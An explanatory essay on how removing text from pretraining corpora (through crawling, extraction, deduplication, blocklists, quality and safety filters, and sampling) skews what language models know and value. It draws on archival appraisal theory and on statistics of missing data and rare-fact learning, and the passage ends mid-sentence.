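# How removing content from pretraining corpora skews what language models know and value

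## How a pretraining corpus is assembled and where text is removed

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to predict from a pretraining corpus, a collection of text that in current systems runs to trillions of words, most of them from the public web. The people who build these collections discard most of the text they gather. Much of what they discard is repetition or junk, some belongs to publishers who object, and some describes things the builders would rather a model did not learn. A model learns nothing directly from discarded pages, so the builders' decisions affect which facts it can supply and which judgements its answers lean towards.

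### What a model learns from

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Apertus, a family of openly documented models from a group of Swiss research institutions, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, and by the reckoning in *Apertus* (2025) 4,096 tokens come to about 3,000 words. During pretraining the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. For a text of $n$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_n$, the quantity that training drives down is

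$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probabilities to the right tokens. Only documents in the corpus contribute to it. Anything the model picks up about a missing document's subject has to come from other documents.

The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not dependably answer a question or turn down a request. Post-training teaches it to do both. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a typical sequence, in which the model trains on example conversations, then on problems with checkable answers, then on pairs of better and worse replies. The smaller of the two Apertus models goes through one more stage, which fits its behaviour to a published charter of principles. Pretraining still takes most of the computing. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that it took over 90% for Olmo 3, an open model from the non-profit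 Allen Institute for AI.

The main raw material for most corpora is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit foundation of the same name has collected since 2008. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected over two weeks. Corpus builders combine many such crawls. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pooled all Common Crawl data from before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. Companies add other material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler, licensed datasets, some users' chats, machine-generated text and acquired physical texts.

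### One page on its way through

Suppose a poultry keeper writes a long post on a hobby forum about the bird flu that killed her flock. It has a table of dates and deaths, some guesses about how the virus got in, and advice on disinfecting a coop. Developers order the steps of assembling a corpus differently, and some skip one or two, but a post like this would be subject to most of them.

**Crawling.** A forum's owner decides first, and can put the site behind a login or post a machine-readable opt-out asking AI crawlers to keep away, usually in a file called robots.txt. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) mentions a registry for opt-outs that Common Crawl launched in 2025. The person who wrote a post has no say in this decision unless she owns the forum. Even if the owner doesn't object, the post is collected only if the crawler happens to visit its page.

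**Text extraction.** The crawler stores the page's code, including the menus and adverts around the post, and an extraction program pulls out the running text. Engineers choose the program for its speed and its effect on test scores. Li and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on text from three sources. The models trained on text from two extraction programs scored about 24, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, while the model trained on Common Crawl's own extracted text scored 20.7. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, wrote its own extraction program because open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An extraction program might well corrupt or drop the keeper's table too.

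**Language.** A small classifier then predicts the language of each page. *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus, keeps a page if the classifier's confidence that it is English exceeds 0.5. Olmo 3 also keeps only English, whereas the Apertus corpus holds text in 1,811 languages. Developers choose which languages to keep based on their intended users, regardless of a page's quality.

**Deduplication.** Olmo 3 removed copies in three rounds. The first compared fingerprints of whole documents and cut 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion. The second searched for near-copies and left 9.8 billion. The third cut repeated passages from the remaining pages, removing 14% of the text and leaving 9.7 billion pages. The main reason was efficiency, since a model gains little from the same text after a handful of passes. Li and colleagues add that deduplication reduces memorisation. If another site has copied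 the keeper's post, the near-copy round keeps the version with the latest crawl date, which may not be hers.

**Blocklists and simple rules.** A filter is any rule or program that determines what stays in a corpus. One of the crudest is a blocklist, which removes or flags text containing listed words; some builders apply a similar list to web addresses. CuraWeb's builders combined public lists of spam and adult sites with their own rules, reducing the corpus from 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion. People outside the project therefore partly determined what it contains. According to *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024), C4, a much-reused corpus of web text from 2019, excludes every document containing even one entry from a list of "bad words". A single listed word, even inside a quotation, would have been enough to exclude the post.

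Other rules drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or have too few letters relative to symbols. Developers often copy these rules from earlier projects, and the thresholds work poorly for some kinds of writing. When Reflection tested a standard set on the mathematical, scientific and programming web pages it had chosen to keep, the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each field.

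**Quality.** A quality classifier scores each document by how closely it resembles text its developers chose as good examples. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half a random sample of web text. The good examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. They chose these examples and this cut-off because models trained on the resulting text did best on tests, and they found human judgements of quality of limited use for this. The keeper's post might score higher if it reads like an explanation than if it reads like a diary.

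Some developers also screen for knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes such a screen for biological weapons. A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Pages with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, are kept without further checks. In the full design, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples checks the rest. For the main pretraining data, however, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged page, 8.42% of the total, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. A post about how a virus spreads could easily contain two of the terms and be removed.

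**Sampling.** A page can pass every filter and still go unused. Olmo 3 sorted the surviving web pages into 480 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and sources, fitted equations that predict test performance from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. Within each topic, it then gave more weight to the higher quality tiers. Of the 9.67 billion web pages in the pool, 3.15 billion contributed to the final training mix. Some text appears several times in the mix. One collection of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in the mix. The chance that a post on bird flu is included depends on the weight of its bin, which is based on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge, rather than on a decision about the post itself.

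### The share that survives

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran several common filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the pool that Li and colleagues had built, and counted how many tokens each filter left.

| Filter | What it does | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
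| Repetition | Drops pages with too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Drops pages that a classifier does not rate as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Combines the three filters above with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Adds deduplication and a quality classifier to RefinedWeb | 2.1% |

The first three rows show the effect of each filter on its own. From the English filter to RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline, however, each set of rules includes the previous one, so the share of tokens kept falls from 28.2% to 13% to 2.1%. The English filter removes nearly three quarters of the tokens before any check for quality, legality or safety. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 7% of the remaining English text.

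These token counts come from one study of a small sample, and other ways of counting give other figures. Li and colleagues' finished corpus holds 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. This share is probably lower partly because a large pool contains more duplicates than a small sample of it. Olmo 3's final mix draws on about 1.2% of the 252.6 billion web pages its builders started from, but many of the missing pages were copies of pages that stayed. Removing this much text does not always produce the best performance. Mohri and colleagues found that large models, with enough computing power, did better when trained on the unfiltered sample.

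An overall share also hides differences between kinds of text. The share of a group's documents that survives a filter is that group's retention rate, and developers can set it deliberately. Reflection built Beam for coding and reasoning, and treated technical pages separately. Based on the token counts in its report, about 35% of the mathematical web text survived deduplication and filtering, along with 33% of the scientific text, 19% of the text about code, and under 7% of the general English text. A post about bird flu would have been roughly five times as likely to survive if it was classed as scientific text rather than general English.

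### Copyright, quality and safety

Developers who deliberately remove text usually do so for one of three reasons: its owners have not agreed to its use, or they expect it to make the model worse, or they expect it to make the model harmful. The Apertus project kept these reasons apart unusually well. Its builders removed sites that had opted out by January 2025, even from older crawls, which eliminated about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. In nine languages, they separately removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. They replaced e-mail addresses and bank account numbers with markers to protect the people who appear in the corpus, rather than the model's users. They also applied separate quality filters with their own thresholds.

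Other developers describe quality and safety filtering together. In its system card for GPT-5.6, which covers the model's training and risks, OpenAI says it uses "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and reduce risk. For the later GPT-6 Astra, it lists quality filtering, deduplication, safety filtering and attention to opt-outs, but doesn't say how much text each removed.

Some filters serve more than one purpose. Blocking a list of adult sites removes both spam and sexual material. Deduplication saves computing, and because it reduces memorisation, it also makes a model less likely to reproduce a copyrighted passage word for word. The Apertus team did not run its toxicity filter on two collections of educational web pages, reasoning that the quality classifier used to select them had already filtered out toxic text. Reflection worried that its quality classifier might rate documents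 poorly because of their subject, so it tested the classifier on well-written documents about taboo subjects.

It is hard to tell from outside why a source is missing from a corpus. A newspaper that opted out and a forum whose posts scored badly on a quality classifier look equally absent, but a licence might bring back the newspaper and would not bring back the forum.

### What counts as knowledge and as values

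For practical purposes, a model knows a fact if it can produce it when asked or recognise it among alternatives. Multiple-choice tests measure recognition. MMLU, the best-known, covers school and university subjects, and WMDP-Bio, which O'Brien and colleagues used, covers biology with possible military uses. Open questions test whether a model can produce the answer, which is harder. Olmo 3's developers asked some of the same questions in both forms. On a set of real search queries, their larger base model scored 78.0 with answer options and 49.0 without them. On questions from *Jeopardy!*, the scores were 92.3 and 75.3.

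Part of that gap comes from lucky guesses among the options. Models can also exploit shortcuts in the options, so O'Brien and colleagues selected a more robust set of questions and made a fill-in version. For models too small to answer at all, testers can detect partial learning by measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. None of these measures counts facts that a user supplies in the prompt, which a model may handle well without having learned them from its corpus.

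A model's values are the judgements and behaviour it tends to produce, such as which of two moral verdicts it makes more probable, which requests it refuses, and what it does when an instruction would hurt a third party. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or convictions. A value skew is a shift in these tendencies caused by what a corpus contains or lacks. Testers check for it by asking the model to judge a case, comparing the probabilities of opposing answers, or setting up a situation and recording what the model does.

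Refusals are the easiest behaviour to count. Reflection reports that Beam, after post-training, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Post-training directly targets this behaviour, so these figures are weak evidence about the corpus. Testing the base model gives better evidence. But base models do not reliably follow instructions, so testers usually have to recast the question as a passage for the model to continue, and the answer can change with the wording of the passage.

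## What archival theory says about selective preservation

Government offices produce more records than archives can keep, so someone has to decide which ones are worth storing. Archivists call this judgement appraisal, and for about a century they have disagreed over who should make it and by what standard. A developer who filters web pages makes a similar judgement, though usually to improve test scores rather than to preserve records for the future.

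### The dispute over appraisal

Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist, believed that archivists should not choose which records to keep. He published his manual in 1922, when the paperwork of the First World War was, by one estimate, as bulky as everything already in Britain's Public Record Office. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) traces his reasoning to how records are created. An office writes a letter to get something done, then files it for its own use. Since nobody filed it to influence historians, Jenkinson considered it impartial evidence of what the office did. An archivist who keeps only the interesting letters adds a personal judgement to that evidence. He thought historians would choose no better, because they would favour their own subjects and could not know what later researchers would need. He therefore let the office itself decide what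 to destroy, as long as it kept enough for a successor to carry on the work if the entire staff vanished.

This rule protects records from the archivist's bias but not from the office's. It also assumes that offices will weed their own records. Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives doubted that archivists could leave selection to them. Between 1930 and 1952 the US federal government created seven times as many records as in its entire earlier history, and in *Modern Archives* (1956) he made selection the archivist's central task. He looked for two kinds of value to people other than a record's makers. A record has evidential value if it shows how an organisation worked and what it did. It has informational value if it contains useful facts about people, places or events, whoever wrote it. A ministry's file on bird flu might have evidential value because it shows who ordered a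 cull, and informational value because it lists the affected farms. Jenkinson called these ideas on selection "dangerous".

By the 1970s other archivists were complaining that Schellenberg's method tied the record to whatever interested historians at the time. Terry Cook, a Canadian archivist, proposed that archivists first work out which institutions, activities and record-makers matter most in society and how they interact, then keep the records that together document them. Cook was especially interested in dealings between citizens and the state. Carter (2006) points out in *Of Things Said and Unsaid* that the files of prisons, hospitals and residential schools often contain the only surviving information about the people held there. Tschan objects that Cook's method still requires a value judgement, since somebody has to decide which institutions are important.

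A quality classifier comes closest to Schellenberg's test of informational value. It scores each page separately by its content, with little regard for who wrote it or what else they wrote. Schellenberg thought modern records were too bulky to judge one by one, an obstacle that software has removed. But he wanted archivists to consult researchers about what to keep, whereas DataComp-LM relied on test scores. Under Cook's approach, developers would first decide which people and activities a corpus should cover, then look for text about them.

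No developer can fully follow Jenkinson, because even an unfiltered corpus holds only the pages that a crawler visited. But his doubt about predicting future needs is harder to dismiss. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found that large models can do better on unfiltered text, which suggests that a filter tuned for one generation of models may discard text that the next could use.

### Four moments at which silences enter

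The Society of American Archivists defines an archival silence as a gap in the historical record caused by missing or distorted documentation, whether intentional or not. Distortion belongs in the definition because a group can appear often in an archive but only in other people's words.

Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, distinguishes four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts to build a narrative, and decide in retrospect what was significant. One of his examples is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, a colonel in the Haitian Revolution who had probably come from the Congo as a slave. He fought from the first days of the 1791 uprising. In the summer of 1802, after the leading Black generals had gone over to the French, he rebelled again, and by September he and his allies had nearly reversed the military situation in the north.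 Henry Christophe, one of those generals, later killed him, became king of northern Haiti and built a palace called Sans Souci.

Several of the documents that Trouillot quotes about the colonel come from the colonel's enemies. A French official who spent one night as a prisoner in his camp described him only as a slave and "a very bad lot". The surviving papers also include French generals' letters about the trouble he was causing. Later historians mention his death, but rarely in detail. Guides at the palace say its name is the Haitian word for "carefree", and few volunteer that it was also a man's name. According to a review by Maxwell (2011), European visitors assumed that Christophe had borrowed the name from the palace at Potsdam.

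Yet Trouillot found enough evidence for the colonel's story in the existing sources, poor as they were, and only had to rearrange it. He could not have done this if nobody had written anything down. He separates the moments for this reason, although he warns that they overlap in practice and do not exactly describe any single history.

The same scheme fits a language model fairly well. Take again the poultry keeper who posted about bird flu on a hobby forum.

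| Moment | Equivalent for a language model | How the keeper's experience could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Making sources | People write and publish text, or do not | She tells her neighbours about the outbreak but never writes about it |
| Assembling archives | Crawling, filtering, deduplication and sampling | The forum opts out, or a filter removes her post |
| Retrieving facts | A trained model answers a question | The model trained on her post but does not produce its details |
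| Giving significance | People rely on answers, and developers choose tests and reuse corpora | No test covers backyard flocks, so nobody notices the gap |

Nearly all the filters in a pipeline belong to the second row, so loosening them cannot restore text that nobody wrote or digitised. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) uses a collection of 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought from the early 1700s onwards. Its researchers chose the collection partly because it includes interviews and trial transcripts that had never circulated widely, and which they expected to be missing from the book datasets used for training. They also note that digital collections generally under-represent Black history. Anyone who wants such material in a corpus has to find it and often scan it. Ishmael's *Reclaiming history* compares Jenkinson's manual with an essay from the same period by Arthur Schomburg,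 a collector of Black history who had a radically different idea of what archival collecting was for.

A record can survive and still be hard to find. Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) describe about 10,000 wills of the Dutch East India Company, mostly from the eighteenth century, which survive in the Dutch National Archives. Nineteenth-century archivists indexed the wills by name, but listed only the European men who had made them. They left out wives who had made joint wills with their husbands, as well as the local and enslaved people who appear as beneficiaries, creditors or property. The wills still contain these names, so the researchers annotated 68,429 mentions and other details to help train software that could find them. A language model may likewise have trained on a document whose contents it rarely produces. In that case, the remedy is to change how the model is trained or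 questioned rather than which documents are filtered out.

Significance also feeds back into assembly, because a subject that no test covers has little influence on which pages developers keep.

### Loss, exclusion and refusal

The archivist Verne Harris, whom Carter quotes, describes what archives preserve as "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Offices throw records away, archivists reject others, and some of what remains decays. How people should respond to missing records depends on why they are missing as well as how many there are.

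Some losses are accidental. According to Tschan, German bombs destroyed 60% of Britain's First World War records, whose volume had prompted Jenkinson to write about appraisal. Accidental losses from a corpus include pages that the crawler never reached, sites that went offline, and tables that an extraction program garbled. Nobody decided that this content was worthless, so if a copy exists, a developer can restore it without overruling anyone's judgement.

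Other silences come from people with power over the record. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, mention the Gestapo officers who burned their organisation's papers at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. Moss and Thomas, in *Archival Silences*, question whether "silence" is too benign a word for such destruction and concealment. Exclusion can also happen without any intent to conceal. Carter describes archives that ignored the oral traditions of Native North American groups because they did not recognise them as records, and says that archivists short of money or understanding exclude people without consciously deciding to. Most exclusion by corpus filters probably resembles these cases more than the burning of files, because an engineer adopts a rule about what a normal page looks like that also excludes people whose pages look different.

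Some groups also choose to stay out of archives. Drawing on feminist writing on rhetoric, Carter distinguishes unnatural silence, which others impose, from natural silence, which a person or group chooses. A marginal community may distrust a state archive or prefer to pass on its stories orally. It may also set up its own archive, as lesbian and gay Canadians did. Carter wants archivists to oppose imposed silences but respect chosen ones, even if later generations are worse off. In Carter's view, archivists should invite a group to contribute and accept that it may decline.

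An opt-out is a chosen silence. By Carter's reasoning, a developer could ask for permission or offer a licence, but should not treat the missing text as a defect and replace it with a copy from another site or an older crawl.

The comparison has limits. Carter is defending people with little power, while a site's owner may be a large media company holding out for a better price. He also excludes silences that the powerful create to hide wrongdoing, and a firm could use the same robots.txt file to keep its safety recalls out of AI training. If the hobby forum opts out, its owner has chosen silence, but the poultry keeper may have wanted as many people as possible to learn from her mistakes, which makes the silence closer to exclusion for her. Carter admits that archivists will often struggle to tell a free choice from a forced one, and recommends investigating and talking with the group. A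 developer at least has an explicit request from the site, but that request doesn't show what its contributors wanted.

### Lessons for corpus builders

Jo and Gebru made the best-known attempt to apply archival practice to machine learning. They place ways of collecting data on a scale from laissez-faire, where people take whatever is available, to interventionist, where trained staff select material for a stated purpose. Most web corpora sit near the laissez-faire end. Filtering alone does not move them far, because it still starts with what is easy to crawl.

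Their lessons fall under five headings:

- **Inclusivity:** publish a mission statement that names the subjects or groups a collection should cover, and look for material that fits it.
- **Consent:** let communities contribute their own material and set terms for its use, as Indigenous groups do on a platform called Mukurtu.
- **Power:** form consortia, so that smaller institutions can share the costs of collecting and storing data.
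- **Transparency:** keep records of what people added or rejected, and have more than one person review the decisions.
- **Ethics and privacy:** employ professional data collectors who answer to an enforceable code of conduct.

Jo and Gebru try these ideas out on WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for its 2019 model GPT-2. It contained about 8 million documents linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes, so Reddit users' interests decided which pages qualified. A 2013 survey found that the site's American users were more likely than other people to be male, young and urban. Jo and Gebru draft a mission statement that would make this limitation plain. They then outline a second collection, of English from Americans who seldom write online. Its staff would work with community archives, record oral histories and send collecting kits to rural areas. This is close to Cook's method,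 since it starts from the people missing from the record.

The proposal is based on a comparison. They did not build the second collection or train a model on it. They acknowledge that full-time staff and careful records become expensive at the scale of the web, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep data private. A more selective process would also give the selectors more power, which is close to Jenkinson's original complaint. They suggest spreading decisions over several people and levels of review, as archives do, instead of leaving them to a single engineer.

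Desai and colleagues treat pretraining corpora as informal archives because people reach knowledge through both, and both confer authority on what they contain. A corpus acquires this authority when researchers cite it, train models on it or associate it with a respected institution. For example, academics compiled BookCorpus, a collection of books, to train a model that compared sentences. Google's researchers then reused it for their language model BERT, and other developers followed. Critics later found problematic content and probable copyright violations, but by then copies were circulating that its makers did not control. Desai and colleagues also object to calling a corpus "general purpose", because the label can suggest that it is comprehensive when its builders have deliberately left things out.

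Some archivists reply that such borrowing should start with provenance, the record of where material came from and how people handled it. AI researchers who trace provenance mostly want to identify a dataset's source, licence and rights holder. The archival principle also requires keeping one creator's records together and in their original order, because the meaning of a letter depends on the letters around it. These archivists also doubt that a standard form can document provenance without trained people to investigate and interpret a collection's history.

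A typical pipeline does badly by this standard because several of its steps separate a text from its surroundings. For example, a poultry keeper's advice on disinfectant could end up in a corpus without the later post that corrected it.

Corpora built from library collections can have better provenance. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, assembled 242 billion tokens of public-domain books from Harvard Library's collections, aiming to keep a clear chain of provenance. But knowing where text came from does not make it representative. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text, 97.68% of it from this collection, and reports that the corpus centres on the United States and Britain and contains no records from other English-speaking regions. Librarians had already done much of the selecting when they acquired the books.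 Provenance lets the developers see and report this skew, but they would need other books to correct it.

### Where a corpus differs from an archive

Cook's demand that a collection document society as a whole is weaker for a corpus than for an archive, because a corpus exists to make a model perform well rather than to preserve records. Developers of a coding model can reasonably leave out parish newsletters and family letters. The demand is stronger when a company offers a model as a general source of knowledge, because people will then ask it questions they might otherwise take to a library or archive. In either case, a mission statement helps outsiders judge the selection by stating its purpose.

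Archivists also handle many documents that exist nowhere else. Material they reject may be destroyed, as Desai and colleagues note, and this limits what anyone can know later. Leaving a page out of a corpus usually destroys nothing. The page may remain online or in Common Crawl's archive, other pages may report the same facts, and the next developer can include it, so not every removed page is lost knowledge. Loss is more likely when a page holds facts nobody else recorded, such as the keeper's table of dates and deaths, or when developers copy one another's filters, because the next corpus will then omit the same pages.

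Corpora sometimes preserve text by accident. So many people have copied the 2019 crawl behind C4 that its contents are unlikely to disappear. Desai and colleagues point out that a corpus could hold the only surviving version of a page that its owner has edited or deleted. But a corpus would be a poor replacement for a web archive, since most corpora keep the words and discard the images.

Archives and pretraining corpora differ most in how people use them. When a historian cites a letter, readers can look up who wrote it and how far to trust that person. Trouillot could recognise the French official as a hostile witness and still learn from him where Sans Souci had his camp. A model learns from millions of documents together. It may learn from context that French generals disliked rebels, but its answer need not show which documents shaped it. Archivists also annotate offensive records, but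 a note in a catalogue has no effect on pretraining unless a developer adds it to the text. Models that search the web can cite pages, including some that their corpora lacked, but this narrows the difference only for questions on which they run a search.

Because of this blending, recording what was rejected and why, as archivists do, matters even more for a corpus. A historian may notice that a run of files stops in 1941 and ask what happened to the rest, but someone reading a model's answer has no files to inspect. Unless the developer recorded the removals, that reader cannot tell whether a gap exists because the crawler missed a page, a blocklist excluded it, or its owner refused permission.

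## How removing documents changes what a model learns

If a filter discards four fifths of a group's documents, the group's share of the corpus can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on what proportion of the other documents the filter discards. Whether the model loses any knowledge depends on what information the discarded documents contained and how many other documents contained it too.

### The arithmetic of selection

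A group can be any set of documents, such as those in one dialect, on one subject or from one kind of site. Let $p(g)$ be the share of documents that belong to group $g$ before filtering, and $r(g)$ the group's retention rate. Its share afterwards is

$$p'(g)=\frac{p(g)\,r(g)}{\sum_h p(h)\,r(h)},$$

where the sum covers every group, including $g$, and equals the fraction of all documents that survive.

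Suppose hobby forum posts make up 5% of a million documents, and a filter keeps 20% of those posts and 40% of everything else. That leaves 10,000 forum posts and 380,000 other documents, so the forums' share falls to 2.6%. If the filter had kept 20% of everything, the share would have stayed at 5%. If it had kept 20% of the forum posts but only 10% of everything else, the share would have risen to 9.5%. The filter removes 40,000 forum posts in all three cases.

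Mild filters can have the same effect when developers apply several in a row. If each of three filters keeps forum posts at 0.8 times the rate of other pages, the ratio of forum posts to other pages falls to 51% of its starting value (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The forums' 5% share again drops to 2.6%. A group that started with half the corpus would end with 34%.

This calculation only works if each rate is measured on the documents that reached that filter. Filters often remove the same pages. In Mohri and colleagues' figures, the stop-word, repetition and English filters would together have left 6.4% of the tokens if they had acted independently. RefinedWeb's filters, which include all three and some others, left 13%. A developer who wants to know what happened to a group therefore has to count its documents after every step. Counting tokens is better, because training averages over tokens and some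 groups write shorter pages.

### Random and non-random gaps

Retention rates measure how much was lost, but not whether the surviving documents resemble the missing ones. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when statisticians can safely ignore the process that made data go missing. Statisticians now usually distinguish three cases, although Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that people had used the name of one case, “missing at random”, inconsistently.

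Data are missing completely at random if every item has the same chance of going missing, as when a faulty disk loses a random tenth of all pages. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on information that remains on record, as when a crawler records each site's size and takes fewer pages, chosen at random, from small sites. A developer could correct for this by giving the small sites' pages more weight, but ordinary pretraining does not do this by default. Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing content itself, even after accounting for everything on record.

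Many content filters fall into this last category. Suppose half the forum posts about bird flu describe flocks that died and half describe flocks that recovered. A filter for gruesome text keeps 20% of the posts about deaths and 80% of the posts about recoveries. Only 20% of the remaining posts describe deaths, which makes the disease look much milder than it was. If the developer collects ten times as many posts and uses the same filter, the model will train on ten times as many posts about deaths, but they will still make up 20% of the total.

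Meng gives an exact formula for this kind of error. In Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the gap between the average of the recorded data and the true average is

$$\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma,$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the population on record and $\sigma$ measures how much the quantity varies. The remaining term, $\rho$, is the correlation between an individual's value and whether the data include that individual. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero. Meng compares it to stirring soup, after which one spoonful is enough to judge the flavour, however big the pot.

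In a large population, even a tiny correlation makes estimates much less accurate. Meng estimated a $\rho$ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, using a survey on the 2016 US presidential election. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would predict his share of the vote no better than a random sample of about 400. A similar problem affected surveys of vaccination in India. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median sample of 25,000 had an average error of 37%, while one with a median of 2,700 had an average error of 14%.

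Meng's formula is about averages, and a language model learns much more than an average. It can learn how bird flu differs between ducks and hens even if there are too few posts about ducks. Mohri and colleagues suspect that large models are robust to changes in how often a kind of text appears, but not to text that gives wrong answers, such as repeated statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France. By that reasoning, removing half of all posts about bird flu regardless of content would do less harm than removing most of the posts in which the birds died. Removing those posts could cause the model to get the death rate wrong even if every remaining post were true.

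### Repeated facts and rare ones

Removing a document may not stop a model from learning a fact if other documents report it too. Suppose a filter keeps each document with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. A fact with one source has a 20% chance of surviving, a fact with ten has an 89% chance, and a fact with thirty is almost certain to survive. But sources are often not independent. If all thirty are posts on one forum, a single opt-out removes them all. Facts in news articles are more likely to survive, because other sites republish the articles. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, suggest this as one reason removing news sites barely changed their models' test scores.

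A model also needs more than one surviving document to learn most facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on the rare facts, so the questions about rare facts were not simply harder. The counts are rough, because only a third of the documents the researchers checked contained a full answer.

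Researchers trained one model on C4, a web corpus from 2019, and another on the same corpus after removing every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply for facts that had appeared in many documents and hardly changed for facts that had appeared in few. The original model already answered questions about the rarer facts poorly, so its accuracy on them had little room to fall, and the small change does not show that rare facts are safe to remove.

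Using a different corpus would not have helped much either, because a fact with few relevant documents in one corpus usually had few in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions by number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

**Models can fail to learn facts that make up a small share of their training text.** In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with varying shares of invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the text or less. At 40%, it answered 80% of questions about them correctly. Longer training did not make up for a low share. A model with 70 million parameters still had almost no accuracy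 at a 20% share, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a matter of limited capacity. Training reduces the average error over the whole corpus, so a small model does better to spend its capacity on common patterns in web text than on one person's birthday. Their theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to

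$$\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}},$$

where $M$ is the size of the model and $\alpha$ measures how quickly its error on web text falls with size. In their experiments the exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. All these models were small, and no real set of facts makes up 30% of a corpus, so the thresholds themselves do not carry over to commercial systems. But the researchers found the same kind of relationship in three families of open models that they tested on facts from Wikipedia.

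This year's model may therefore be able to learn a fact that was too rare for last year's, so removing that fact now loses more knowledge. Gu and colleagues warn that tests on small models can miss this loss entirely. Olmo 3's developers chose their mix of topics by training tiny models, so their method has this weakness.

For the same reason, removing documents at random can sometimes increase what a model knows. When Gu and colleagues discarded nearly half of the biographies at random and showed the rest more often, accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 40%. The model could no longer learn about the discarded people, but it had learned almost nothing about them from the full set.

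How well a model learns a fact also depends on how the fact is repeated. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes how a model gradually forgets a fact between encounters. If the encounters are too far apart, the model never learns the fact well enough to state it. Paraphrases slow the forgetting more than exact copies do. Ten keepers' separate accounts of an outbreak should therefore teach a model more than ten copies of one account, and deduplication should remove less knowledge than the number of deleted pages suggests.

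**Facts that a model cannot work out.** A model can work out some facts without a document that states them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe. If the poultry keeper's post gives the dates on which two hens died, a model can calculate the number of days between the deaths, but not the dates themselves.

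*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower limit on a base model's errors about arbitrary facts from the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in training. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species seen only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a corpus, many others are missing from it, and a model that answers questions about the missing facts anyway will often be wrong. A filter that reduces several sources for a fact to one increases the number of facts that appear only once.

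**What newer models recall.** In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need over a quintillion parameters to match people on rare facts. Models have since improved much faster than that estimate implied, but rarity still matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored them for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted the curve

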